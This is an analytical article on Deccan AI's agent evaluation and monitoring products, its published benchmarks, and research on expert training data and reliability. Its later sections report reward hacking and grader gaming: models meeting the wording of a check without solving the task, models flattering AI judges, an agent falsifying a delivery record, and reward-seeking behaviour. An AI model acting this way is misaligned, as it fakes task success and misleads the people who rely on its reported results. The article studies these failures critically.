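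The estimated completion rate depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. An agent that misunderstands one supplier's invoices may get several steps wrong in one task and none in the others. With the same 99% accuracy at every step, the completion rate could be as high as 99% if all the errors fell in the same few tasks, or as low as 80% if no task contained more than one error.

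The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious and easy to repair. An agent that searches for the wrong invoice number can search again, but if it pays the wrong supplier, the money may be unrecoverable. An agent that checks its own work will also sometimes introduce an error into a step that was right, as with the falsified delivery record.

The number of steps in a task also depends on who counts them. Deccan AI's catalogue includes 20 expert demonstrations of work in Blender, Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel, with 10,745 logged actions, or about 537 per demonstration. An agent that got 99% of those actions right would complete fewer than one demonstration in 200 without a mistake. Most of the mistakes would be trivial, such as a click in the wrong place, so noticing mistakes matters more in this kind of work than rarely making them. The company doesn't say what completion rate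 or task length would count as superaccurate.

### Helix

Helix, Deccan AI's monitoring product, relies more on judgment than STARK does, because nobody has worked out the correct end state in advance when an agent handles real invoices. It records a trace of each case and scores it against a rubric written by experts. Sajo Mathews, who leads machine learning at the company, told Dun & Bradstreet that the traces include the agent's tool use, any approvals and the path to each decision. Mathews said fixed checks, AI evaluators and human reviewers all contribute to the assessment.

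Suppose Kestrel starts listing delivery charges separately, and the agent begins to hold Kestrel's invoices because the totals no longer match the orders. The share of traces that meet the rubric falls from 96% to 88%, below the customer's threshold of 92%, so Helix sends an alert. It also groups the failures by type, and the largest group involves delivery charges. The accountants decide how to treat these charges, someone updates the agent's instructions, and an invoice with a separate delivery charge becomes a new test for every later version of the agent. Customers can fully automate the scoring or send a person certain events, such as a breach of the rubric or an update to the underlying model.

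The threshold has to allow for chance. If the agent's true rate is 96% and Helix scores 50 cases a day, the rate will fall below 92% on about one day in 20 by chance alone. With 1,000 cases a day, this would almost never happen. A customer with few cases has to accept either false alarms or slower warnings.

The rubric is a more serious limitation. If it has no criterion for paying the right supplier, Helix can give a high score to a payment that went to the wrong one. An AI evaluator may also misread the invoice in the same way the agent did. Human reviewers can catch some of these errors, but only in the cases they see.

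Helix's general method is common in the industry. Red Hat, a business software company, scores live traffic in a similar way. In its example, an agent can fail real customers while still passing its old tests because another program has changed the format of its responses. micro1, a rival of Deccan AI, offers rubric design, diagnosis of failures, training data aimed at those failures, and monitoring in a single service. Deccan AI's main argument for choosing Helix is the quality of its experts.

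### EnterpriseOS and the problem of grading one's own work

With EnterpriseOS, Deccan AI provides the agents as well as monitoring them. The company's *Infrastructure for AI-Native Enterprise Operations* describes four layers. Process Studio turns a company's procedures and regulations into precise instructions, and Workflow Agents carry them out. Helix then checks the results, and the Reinforcement Loop feeds corrections back into the system. People work alongside every layer, for example by preparing the instructions or handling cases the agents can't.

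The "Reinforcement Loop" may not involve reinforcement learning, despite its name. On a newer EnterpriseOS site, Deccan AI calls the corresponding layer Optimize and says it feeds evidence from past cases into the agent's prompts (its written instructions) and retrieval (how it looks up documents). Such changes are quick and easy to reverse, but they don't alter the underlying model. The company offers to tune the model separately if a general-purpose one isn't precise enough.

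Customers can choose among three operating models. In the self-managed model, the customer's own team runs the agents on Deccan AI's platform. In the co-managed model, Deccan AI helps build and validate the agents, but the customer is responsible for running them. In the fully managed model, which Deccan AI markets to companies that want to replace an outsourcing firm, Deccan AI runs the whole operation to agreed service levels. Mathews said businesses currently prefer AI assistants and partly automated work to full autonomy, so even a fully managed operation is likely to involve many human decisions.

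A fully managed contract gives Deccan AI a stake in the grades it gives its own agents. Its experts help define a correct result, its agents do the work, and its product Helix scores them. The company also produces a signed quality report before the agents start. Suppose the contract promises 98% accuracy on 10,000 invoices a month, and the agents make 300 mistakes, so the true accuracy is 97%. If Helix misses 100 of those mistakes, the reported accuracy is 98% and the company appears to have met its target. A rubric that is vague about delivery charges could easily cause Helix to miss that many, without any dishonesty.

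Passing difficult cases to people can have a similar effect. If the agents hand off 1,500 of the hardest invoices, their accuracy on the other 8,500 may look excellent. The customer needs to know both that accuracy and how many invoices went to people, because it is paying for the people as well.

Deccan AI says that EnterpriseOS logs every decision with the reasons for it, and that human reviewers examine the outputs Helix flags. The newer site adds that quality control checks every layer "independently of the team performing the improvement". This separation should help, because reviewers are more likely to report a fault in someone else's work. But both teams appear to belong to Deccan AI, and the company still benefits from a good grade.

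The logs are a better safeguard if the customer uses them. EnterpriseOS runs on the customer's infrastructure, according to the April post, so a customer could draw a random sample of cases and have its own accountants or an outside firm grade them again. The sample would have to be large. Among 200 invoices, an accuracy of 97% would mean about six mistakes and 98% about four, a difference that could easily be chance. Among 2,000, the figures would be about 60 and 40, a difference much less likely to be chance. The graders should also check the rubric, because even a complete log can't show whether the rule an agent followed was a good one.

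Deccan AI says "we confidently claim our systems are more reliable", and bases this on its evaluation work for companies such as Google and Snowflake. That experience is relevant, but it doesn't measure how reliable the systems are. The product pages describe in reasonable detail what a customer can buy, but they don't include an error rate from a live EnterpriseOS operation, the share of failures that Helix misses, or how much a model improves after training in STARK.

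## What Deccan AI's published model evaluations found

Deccan AI's published studies test other companies' models rather than its own products, so they don't supply the error rates missing from its product pages. Outsiders can still use them to examine the kind of work it sells, including expert-written tasks, verifiers, rubrics and human grading. Newer models have replaced those in the main studies, so the scores are of little use for choosing a model today.

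### Consulting tasks with traps

The most detailed study, *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), tested three deep research agents on 70 management consulting tasks. All three authors work at Deccan AI. Deep research agents are AI systems that search, read many documents and write a report. The study covered two specialised research agents, OpenAI's o3-deep-research and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which ran as a general model with web search.

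Consulting experts wrote the tasks, each with two to four files such as spreadsheets and PDFs. In 18 tasks the agent had to find a few relevant facts among many irrelevant ones, and in another 18 it had to follow a strict format. Thirteen limited which sources the agent could use, and another 13 required it to work out quantities that the files didn't state. In the other eight, one small error would ruin the whole answer.

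Many tasks contain traps. In one, a fashion company ships 4,500 containers a year and must choose between a fixed contract and the spot market. The contract costs $2,200 per container, or $9.9 million in total. The spot market costs $1,100 per container plus a charge for 1.8 tons of fuel. The company's policy file includes a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton, but its rules require the current market price. At the placeholder price, the spot market costs $8.19 million and looks cheaper. At the market price of $620 a ton, it costs $9.97 million, so the company should sign the contract.

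Each task has about 15 verifiers, yes-or-no checks that a human expert applies. A former consultant also grades the report from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance, execution and format. The combined score gives equal weight to the percentage of verifiers passed and the average grade, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. A report that passes 80% of its verifiers and gets grades of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 scores 80. A zero on any criterion makes the combined score zero, so a report with grades of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 scores zero despite having the same average grade.

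To be accepted, a report needs an average grade of at least 2.5, at least 80% of its verifiers and no zeros. Few met this standard:

| | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of verifiers passed | 60.2% | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Average grade (0 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Reports with at least one zero | 7 of 70 | 21 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
| Combined score | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Combined score without the zero rule | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
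| Reports accepted | 11 of 70 | 9 of 70 | 9 of 70 |

The human graders' scores ruled out 30 of the 59 reports that passed at least 80% of their verifiers. A customer who relied on the verifiers alone would have accepted about twice as many reports as one who also used the grades.

The ranking of the agents is much less certain. The differences in acceptance could easily be due to chance, and so could o3's lead over Gemini on the combined score. o3's lead over Claude passes a strict statistical test, but about half of it comes from the zero rule. Claude also seems to have had trouble opening the files. The graders' comments suggested that it hadn't read them in 27 tasks, compared with three for o3 and four for Gemini. These counts are rough, because another AI model classified the comments and a simpler program often gave different results. Still, some of Claude's failures may have come from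 the way the researchers connected it to the files.

Asthana and colleagues misread some of their own results. o3 received exactly seven zeros on each criterion, and only seven of its reports contained any zeros, so each of those reports must have scored zero on everything, perhaps because the agent crashed. The researchers instead conclude that o3 fails mildly and evenly. They also say that Gemini received more zeros than the other two agents combined, but Gemini had 74 and the others had 97.

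More seriously, parts of the paper still describe an earlier version with 42 tasks, in which Claude came first and o3 last. Claude led o3 by 20.7 points in that version, but o3 leads by 22.9 in the final one. If the final 70 tasks include those 42 with the same scores, o3 must have beaten Claude by an average of 88 points out of 100 on the 28 new tasks, which isn't believable for an agent with so few accepted reports. Either the researchers ran or graded the earlier tasks again, or someone swapped the two agents' names in one version.

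New runs seem more likely, because o3 failed to read the files in 20 tasks in an earlier version and only three in the final one. The researchers attribute this change to variation between runs. But one table lists 11 accepted reports under Claude that are attributed to o3 elsewhere, so a mix-up is also possible. If the ranking did reverse between runs, the statistical test is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't account for variation between runs.

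### Mistakes in the answer keys

Three of the paper's five worked examples have faults. In the shipping task, the right decision changes at a fuel price of about $611 a ton. Asthana and colleagues put the market price at around $600 to $650, but their answer key gives a decision only for prices above $612, when the agent should choose the contract. The key doesn't cover an agent that finds a price of $605 and should therefore recommend the spot market.

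Another task asks for a manufacturer's annual costs in crores. The answer key multiplies ₹103 per item by 1.5 million items and gets ₹154.5 crore, but the correct answer is ₹154.5 million, or ₹15.45 crore. Unless the key misstates the number of items, an agent that calculated correctly would fail. The task is about following the format exactly, but it asks for all amounts in crores to two decimal places, which would turn a unit cost of ₹103 into 0.00.

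The third example has a better trap. A call centre's average call takes 6.8 minutes, and a slide gives the best companies' average as 5.5. A footnote corrects that to 6.2 because the lower figure excludes complex calls and other work, so the true gap is 0.6 minutes instead of 1.3. But the instructions also specify the report's last line, which contains the recommendation the agent is supposed to work out.

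An expert with more than 15 years in consulting had vetted every task, and a second reviewer checked each grade. Five examples are too few to estimate how many of the 70 tasks have faults. But Deccan AI's main selling point is the quality of its experts. A customer would expect them to catch a tenfold arithmetic error, which would reward the wrong answer in training.

### Does the type of instruction matter more than the model?

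Deccan AI's *IF Benchmark* tested how well GPT 5.2 High and Gemini 3.0 Pro followed instructions, such as those on length, wording and format. Experts wrote 278 prompts, and three people scored each response from 1 to 5, with the majority deciding. GPT fully satisfied the explicit requirements 70.9% of the time and Gemini 59.4%. The margin of error on this difference is about 8 points, so GPT's lead of 11.5 points is probably real. GPT also led by about 9 points on understanding what the user wanted.

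But GPT broke the required format in 16.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for Gemini. Despite its lower score, Gemini might have been the better choice for a company that feeds the output into other software.

Deccan AI concludes that the type of constraint predicts failure better than the choice of model. Its failure rates for individual constraints partly support this:

| Instruction | GPT 5.2 High | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
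|---|---|---|
| Mention a given word | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | 16.9% | 24.7% |
| Avoid a given word | 14.6% | 25% |
| Write a given number of words | 18.8% | 27.4% |
| Write a given number of sentences | 40% | 28% |
| Produce a table in the required format | 42.6% | 10.6% |

In the first five rows, the two models differ by about 8 points on average, while GPT's failure rate varies by more than 27 points across those rows. In the last row, though, GPT failed four times as often as Gemini at the same instruction. The company doesn't report a statistical comparison of the effects of model and instruction, and two models are too few to show much about how models vary in general.

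In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Purpura, Wang and colleagues at the bank Capital One tested seven models on a larger set of 4,000 prompts, which combined 21 kinds of constraint for writing tasks such as marketing emails. All seven models avoided contradictions at least 99% of the time, but their success at organising text into lists with dashes ranged from 7% to 99%. Because results depend on both the type of constraint and the model, a buyer needs to test the two together.

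In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Vasileva gave 14 models between one and 12 constraints at a time. The models could not reliably follow all of them once there were more than five or six. The failures were roughly independent, so the chance of missing at least one constraint grows with each one added, as the chance of an error does with each step of a long task. A model that satisfies each of six constraints 90% of the time will satisfy all six only about 53% of the time.

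Vasileva also found that the constraints that were hardest to follow on their own weren't the ones where performance fell most when there were many others. Performance on constraints about how parts of the text relate to one another fell 2.4 times as fast as on those about individual words. A company therefore can't use failure rates like those in the table to predict which of its instructions will fail first in a long prompt. Deccan AI doesn't break down its results by the number of constraints.

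On prompts with contradictory instructions, where the right response is to point out the conflict, GPT succeeded 70.5% of the time and Gemini 44.8%. The two were almost equal on prompts without conflicts, so GPT's overall lead probably depended largely on how many contradictory prompts the set included. For prompts whose requirements were in tension but could still all be met, Deccan AI gives Gemini's success rate as 78.6% in one place and 67.3% in another. The first figure would put Gemini ahead of GPT, which scored about 70%, and the second slightly behind.

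*From Compliance to Foresight*, an earlier study by Verma, Sumadhura and colleagues, tested whether strict formats make the content worse. The researchers gave the ChatGPT and Gemini research agents more than 100 PhD-level science prompts, some with an open format and others with a rigid one, such as a particular kind of table. With rigid formats, the share of Gemini's answers rated excellent for format fell from 73% to 44%, while ChatGPT's fell only from 69% to 65%. But ChatGPT's share of excellent forecasts fell from 38% to 27%, while Gemini's stayed at 56%.

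Verma and colleagues conclude that more specific instructions made the answers worse. That may be true, but graders judged answers to the open prompts on whether they were organised sensibly and answers to the rigid prompts on whether they followed exact rules, so some of the fall in format scores could reflect the stricter standard. A better test would ask the same scientific question with both kinds of prompt and compare only the content of the answers.

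### Image models

Deccan AI's *Image Generation Study* compared five models on 40 prompts for creating or editing images. Professional photographers and imaging experts designed and judged the tasks. Each task received three annotations, and a further review when the annotators disagreed. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 87.92%, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 86%, and the other three scored between 75% and 78%.

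The study also counts how often each model beat each of the others. With 40 comparisons, the margin of error for a win rate near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or about plus or minus 15 percentage points. A model that won 24 of 40 comparisons (60%) could have a true win rate anywhere from about 45% to 75%. It would need about 27 wins for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The overall scores are average ratings, so their margin of error depends on how much the gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt. With 40 prompts, a difference of 1.92 points would be clear only if the standard deviation of that gap were below about 6 points, which is a quarter of a point on the study's four-point scale. Ratings of images probably vary more than that, so the top two models are best treated as tied. Their lead of at least 8 points over the rest is more convincing.

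Deccan AI is inconsistent about some details. It gives the average score for legible text as both 64.60% and 65.51%, though the difference is too small to matter in practice. It also says that GPT Image 1 scored highest on "quality adherence", at 85.97%, and later that Nano Banana Pro leads on adherence. The second statement may refer to a narrower measure, but the company doesn't say so, and someone choosing a model mainly for accurate edits could pick the wrong one. The company gives Seedream 4.0 and Flux.1 Kontext the same overall score, 77.76%, but places Seedream slightly higher in the text, so one of the scores may be a copying error.

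### Coding, apps, speech and video

*Anthar Study*, an older evaluation by Jawwad, Advaith and colleagues, tested six coding agents on 43 tasks taken from changes that developers had made to real open-source projects. The agents used the same underlying model where possible, so the comparison was mainly between their designs. Devin got the best results in Python and Aider in JavaScript. With only about 20 tasks in each language, a few different results could have changed the order.

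In *WebApp Study*, another older study, Abhishek, Advaith and colleagues tested five tools that build a web application from a written description, using 53 tasks. The three annotators didn't know which tool had produced each app. Lovable and Bolt scored highest in most categories and Replit was weakest. Google's Firebase handled complete applications well but had occasional bugs and uneven design.

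Outside researchers compared three of the same tools and got partly similar results. In *From Prompt to Product*, Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025) collected 1,071 side-by-side comparisons from 205 people. Replit again came last, but Firebase came first, ahead of Bolt. But when people rated each app separately, Replit scored highest for ease of use and Firebase lowest. The tools may also have changed between the two studies, but whether people compare apps side by side or rate them separately clearly makes a large difference.

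Deccan AI used side-by-side comparisons for VoxClash, its later ranking of text-to-speech models. *Introducing VoxClash*, by Mandal, Aangeeras and colleagues, describes a first version with nine models, three languages and 50 scripts per language. Listeners hear two versions of the same script without knowing which model produced each, and choose the better one. The rankings include margins of error, which makes them easier to interpret than the image scores. Deccan AI now uses native speakers and several voices for each model, and doesn't accept recordings from the companies it ranks.

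In VoxClash 2.0, Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 came first in six of nine languages, according to Deccan AI's *Independent benchmarks that test the limits of frontier models*. Askable also put Sonic 3.6 first, narrowly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash, and Cartesia says the model leads both of Artificial Analysis's speech rankings, according to Compare the Cloud's *Sonic-3.6 takes both Artificial Analysis TTS leaderboard positions for Cartesia*. Deccan AI's CaptionBench compares six models that describe videos. Trained reviewers corrected every caption against the footage and found that models with similar scores made different kinds of mistakes.

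### Are the benchmarks independent?

Deccan AI calls its benchmarks independent, but says on the same page that it wrote them with machine-learning engineers at other companies, which it identifies only by their logos. It also names Google as a customer and ranks Google's models. A supplier might avoid publishing results that would annoy a large customer.

The results don't show an obvious bias towards Google. Its image model came first by a tiny margin, but Gemini scored well below GPT on instructions, and Firebase did better in the outside study than in Deccan AI's. This is only weak reassurance, because a company can choose which studies to publish. Deccan AI doesn't say whether it has held any back.

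Training on similar material may also have given a customer's model an advantage. If Google bought consulting examples from the experts who wrote the 70 tasks, Gemini could have learned their preferred style of report without getting better at consulting in general. Asthana and colleagues don't say whether any of the three developers had bought such data. Deccan AI also sells training data, so a low acceptance rate is good advertising for it, whichever model ranks first.

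To its credit, Deccan AI publishes much more about its methods than a typical advertisement would. The consulting paper gives the scoring formulas, the grading rules and enough worked examples for a reader to find the mistakes in them. The paper acknowledges that only one person graded each report, so it can't measure agreement between graders. Deccan AI says its image study is not a definitive ranking, and that 278 prompts can diagnose problems with following instructions but aren't a full statistical study.

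Asthana and colleagues say in their abstract that all 70 tasks are public, but later say that they will release the tasks and the graders' workbook when the paper is formally published. With the tasks and workbook, outsiders could correct the answer keys, rerun the agents and find out why Claude and o3 changed places.

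## What experiments show about training on expert data and simulated tasks

Deccan AI evaluates models that other companies have already trained, so its results can't show whether expert data improves a model. Rival suppliers and university researchers have tested that by scoring models before and after training. Their experiments can show whether this kind of product works, but none tested Deccan AI's own data, so a buyer would still have to find out whether Deccan AI's version is good.

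### Scores before and after training

One of the larger gains comes from Surge AI, which sells expert-written data and so has an interest in the result. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 training prompts for office work such as scheduling staff and writing business letters. Each prompt has a rubric of 10 to 40 yes-or-no criteria. The researchers used RL to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 of the prompts. The reward for each answer was the share of criteria it met, as judged by another model.

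On the prompts the researchers had held back, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model about 60 times larger, without this training, scored 73.9%. These figures measure criteria met rather than tasks completed. A typical prompt has 19 criteria, so the trained model may still fail most tasks that require meeting all of them.

The gains also carried over to other tests. On MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations, the share of tasks passed rose from 41.1% to 51.2%. On the tasks that require remembering earlier instructions, it rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, although every training prompt was a single message. On AdvancedIF, a test from Meta, the score rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. Mehta and colleagues describe AdvancedIF as independently developed, but Surge AI says in its announcement that it helped Meta build the test. The MultiChallenge result is therefore better evidence that the model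 learned something general.

The researchers trained the model only once, so they don't know how much the scores would vary between runs. They also didn't train a second copy on cheaper rubrics, so the experiment shows that training on this material works, but not that experts had to write it.

A second Surge AI experiment is closer to Deccan AI's STARK. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated computer parts shop with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. A large open model, GLM 4.6, trained on 1,000 customer support tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Its pass rate on 150 new tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. With only 150 test tasks, the margin of error on that gain could be as much as 10 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

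The same model improved from 68.7% to 76.1% on another retail support test. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks in 32 applications, it went from 18.8% to 25.6%. The Toolathlon result is the most encouraging for a company like Deccan AI, because many of the tasks, such as grading coursework or managing servers, have little to do with selling computer parts. Surge AI attributes the improvement to the realism and variety of its simulated shop. It hasn't tested that explanation by training the same model in a simpler shop, but lists this as future work.

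### Learning the test instead of the skill

Training can also produce high scores that overstate a model's general skill. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, a NeurIPS paper, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) examined IFEval, a popular test with 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit. Many leading models scored above 80% on it. The researchers then created IFBench, a test with 58 new kinds of constraint, and models as strong as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The new constraints were harder, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers concluded that most models had overfitted, meaning they had learned the familiar constraints better than the general skill of following instructions.

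RL with automatic checks improved scores on both IFEval and IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues trained with the constraints from IFEval and 29 more kinds that they wrote. An eight-billion-parameter model improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, whose constraints were not used in training.

The model generalised much better when it trained on more kinds of constraint and on prompts that combined several of them. People wrote only a few dozen constraints and the programs to check them, and software combined these into 60,000 to 100,000 training prompts. A supplier may therefore add more value by designing a new kind of task than by having experts write a thousand more of a familiar kind.

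### Experts, crowds and AI-written data

Scale AI, another supplier, ran the comparison that Surge AI left out. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one small model on the same prompts with different rubrics. People wrote one set and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote another. For a third set, an AI model compared pairs of answers during training and added criteria that the human rubrics had missed.

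| Test (scores in %) | Before training | AI-written rubrics | Human rubrics | Human rubrics with AI additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's general prompts, rubric score | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Scale AI's general prompts, win rate | 39.0 | 52.8 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 39.5 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
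| Scale AI's science prompts, rubric score | 33.6 | 37.1 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| Scale AI's science prompts, win rate | 31.9 | 46.4 | 51.8 | 56.5 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

Training with human rubrics produced better results than training with AI-written ones on seven of the nine measures. But four of the nine use Scale AI's own prompts, and two of those score answers with human rubrics like the ones used in training. On the five public measures, human rubrics led on three. Their largest lead on those, about 7 points on AlpacaEval, disappeared after adjusting for answer length, so the model may mainly have learned to write longer answers. Human rubrics with AI additions did better than human rubrics alone on all nine measures.

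In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for human rubrics. They gave AI judges 1,147 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. Judges that used human rubrics were about 27 percentage points more accurate than those that used AI-written ones. The AI-written rubrics often left out requirements that the instruction only implied, such as rest stops on a walking tour for elderly people.

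This is the best support for Deccan AI's argument that AI-written tasks share a model's blind spots. But the study used pairs of answers chosen to be difficult, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers. It also tested judging rather than training, and the gap was much smaller in Scale AI's experiment, which tested training.

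A little expert help may have a large effect. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that AI-written rubrics worked better in training when the model that wrote them could see a good reference answer. An expert could write that answer and leave the criteria to the model. AI-written rubrics are also improving without such help. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method from the data supplier Handshake AI, generates several rubrics, picks the one that best separates good answers from bad, and refines it. Training on the refined rubrics gave 4.5% better performance on a medical test than training on the strongest rival AI-written rubrics. That comparison doesn't show that AI-written rubrics are as good as those written by experts.

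For simpler data, price can matter more than quality. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI-made data on equal budgets, using comparisons between two answers to train models. They estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30 at crowd-worker rates. An AI-made comparison cost one or two cents. At every budget where they tried both, from $100 to $1,000, the AI-made data worked as well as the human data or better.

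Human data overtook AI-made data on general helpfulness only when the budget was much larger, at $13,000 (enough for 10,000 human comparisons), and only for two of the three models tested. It never overtook AI-made data on summarising text. Splitting the $13,000 between the two kinds of data generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better one. The models were scored by an AI judge, which could have favoured answers in the style of other AI models, but in a small check it agreed with two people about as often as they agreed with each other.

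Banerjee and colleagues didn't test experts, who cost far more than $1.30 a comparison. If an expert charged $50 a comparison, the $13,000 would buy only 260. A lab has little reason to pay that much for everyday questions, where AI-made data works well. Paying experts makes more sense for tasks that an AI model can't yet write or judge reliably.

The human data also varied greatly in quality. One dataset consisted of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and models trained on it did worse than untrained ones. *REALM* (2026) describes a training method for crowd work of uneven quality that estimates each person's reliability from the data itself and adjusts for it. On three sets of real crowd annotations, this method beat the strongest alternative by 2.9 points on average. Deccan AI could use such a method to find its most reliable contributors. A lab could also use it to get better results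 from a cheaper crowd.

None of these studies gave the same work to experts and crowd workers and then trained a model on each version. So there is good evidence that expert data improves models and some evidence that human rubrics beat AI-written ones, but little evidence of how much the expertise itself adds.

### Is reliability the main problem?

A91 invested because it thought companies need evaluation and monitoring before they can rely on AI. In a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners, which the CoreCraft paper cites, reliability was the main challenge in developing agents. Newer evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants.

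The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

The test is very strict. Each model answered every question six times. One mistake in the 24 answers for a group would lower the model's score for that group from 100% to 33%, because only a third of the possible selections of four answers to the affected question avoid the mistake.

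The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. It got 16 in a row right 92.4% of the time, compared with about 70% if its errors had been independent, because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong every time. A company like Deccan AI can deal with such errors more easily, since an evaluation can find them and new training data can target them. Across all 18 models, though, only about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed. The rest came from questions that it sometimes got right, where a single test could easily miss the problem.

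These results don't translate directly into failure rates for business agents. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the models would probably do better on a random set of easy questions. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, which matters less for an agent that reads orders from a database. The test also used single questions without tools. People got 90.8% right on one version of each question, but they weren't asked to repeat it.

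Customers can also improve reliability somewhat without buying data, by having a model reason for longer. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 used more computing time to reason about each question, its consistent score rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text and arithmetic.

Surge AI's Toolathlon results are more relevant to agents. Before training, GLM 4.6 solved 32 of the 108 tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 10 in all three. After training, it solved 38 at least once and 19 every time. Among the tasks it solved at least once, the share it solved every time rose from about a third to a half, so practice in the simulated shop seems to have improved reliability as well as ability. But the trained model still failed 70 tasks in all three runs.

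### What fast progress does to demand

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete whole freelance projects. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, half of which had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

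In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%. The best model still fails most projects, but the top success rate has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

Progress like this can make difficult tasks more useful for training at first. At a pass rate of 2.5%, only about 18% of groups of eight attempts would include both a success and a failure, compared with more than 98% at 41.3%. Further progress makes the same tasks too easy. A supplier can therefore expect strong demand for tasks near the limit of models' abilities, but each batch may stay useful for only a few months.

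The supplier's experts face a similar problem. They can correct a model only on tasks they do better than it does, and the number of those tasks is shrinking. Labs can already replace some simple human comparisons with AI-made ones. The remaining work is harder and needs more specialised people, so a lab might buy fewer examples and pay more for each, and its total spending could rise or fall.

Better models should have a different effect on the enterprise business, increasing demand for a product like Helix at least until agents are so reliable that customers see little need to check them. An agent that fails 97% of projects isn't worth deploying, so nobody needs to monitor it, but one that succeeds 41% of the time may be useful with close supervision. However, the labs could supply much of that monitoring themselves.

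Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed rubrics often failed to show whether a project was complete. A design could meet every listed criterion and still look unprofessional, so the evaluators judged the whole work instead. The human grades in Deccan AI's consulting study were consistent with this finding. For the most valuable work, a customer may need experts to judge each result, as well as a good checklist.

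### How a model can game its grader

In one form of reward hacking, a model meets the wording of a check without doing the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give a harmless example in which a user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and wants a long answer that includes certain words and highlights several sections. After too much training on such constraints, the model repeated the required words in bold and never solved the problem.

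A model can also influence a judge that reads its answer. Rezaei and colleagues describe earlier research in which models learned to praise their own advice as highly relevant, which often fooled the AI judge. Longer answers can also sway a judge. This is a particular risk in CoreCraft, where the judge grades the agent's final response. STARK should be less exposed because it also checks the database.

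Some shortcuts exploit mistakes in the grader. One of Surge AI's judges penalised a poem for the phrase "his heart" because the rubric said to avoid alliteration. If nobody had corrected this, the model would have learned to avoid ordinary phrases. A wrong answer key, like the one with the tenfold error in Deccan AI's consulting study, would do more damage. An agent may also tamper with the evidence, as one did when it falsified the delivery record in the invoice task.

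Careful testing of the grader can prevent some of this. Surge AI's experts grade an example answer by hand and check that the AI judge gives the same verdict. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. Scale AI's method of adding criteria during training can catch tricks that nobody foresaw.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried combining two rewards to discourage the model from gaming its training. The model gained an extra point if it met a constraint and a second model rated the answer highly, and it lost half a point if the rating was low. Training on constraints alone had cut its AlpacaEval score, a measure of the quality of its general answers, from 33.5% to 21.3%. The combined reward largely reversed that drop, bringing the score to 31.6%. But it also eliminated most of the improvement on IFBench, where the model scored only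 30%, compared with 44.6% without the second reward.

### Learning to please the grader

RL can teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards good work, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to help the user, so ordinary test scores can't distinguish the two.

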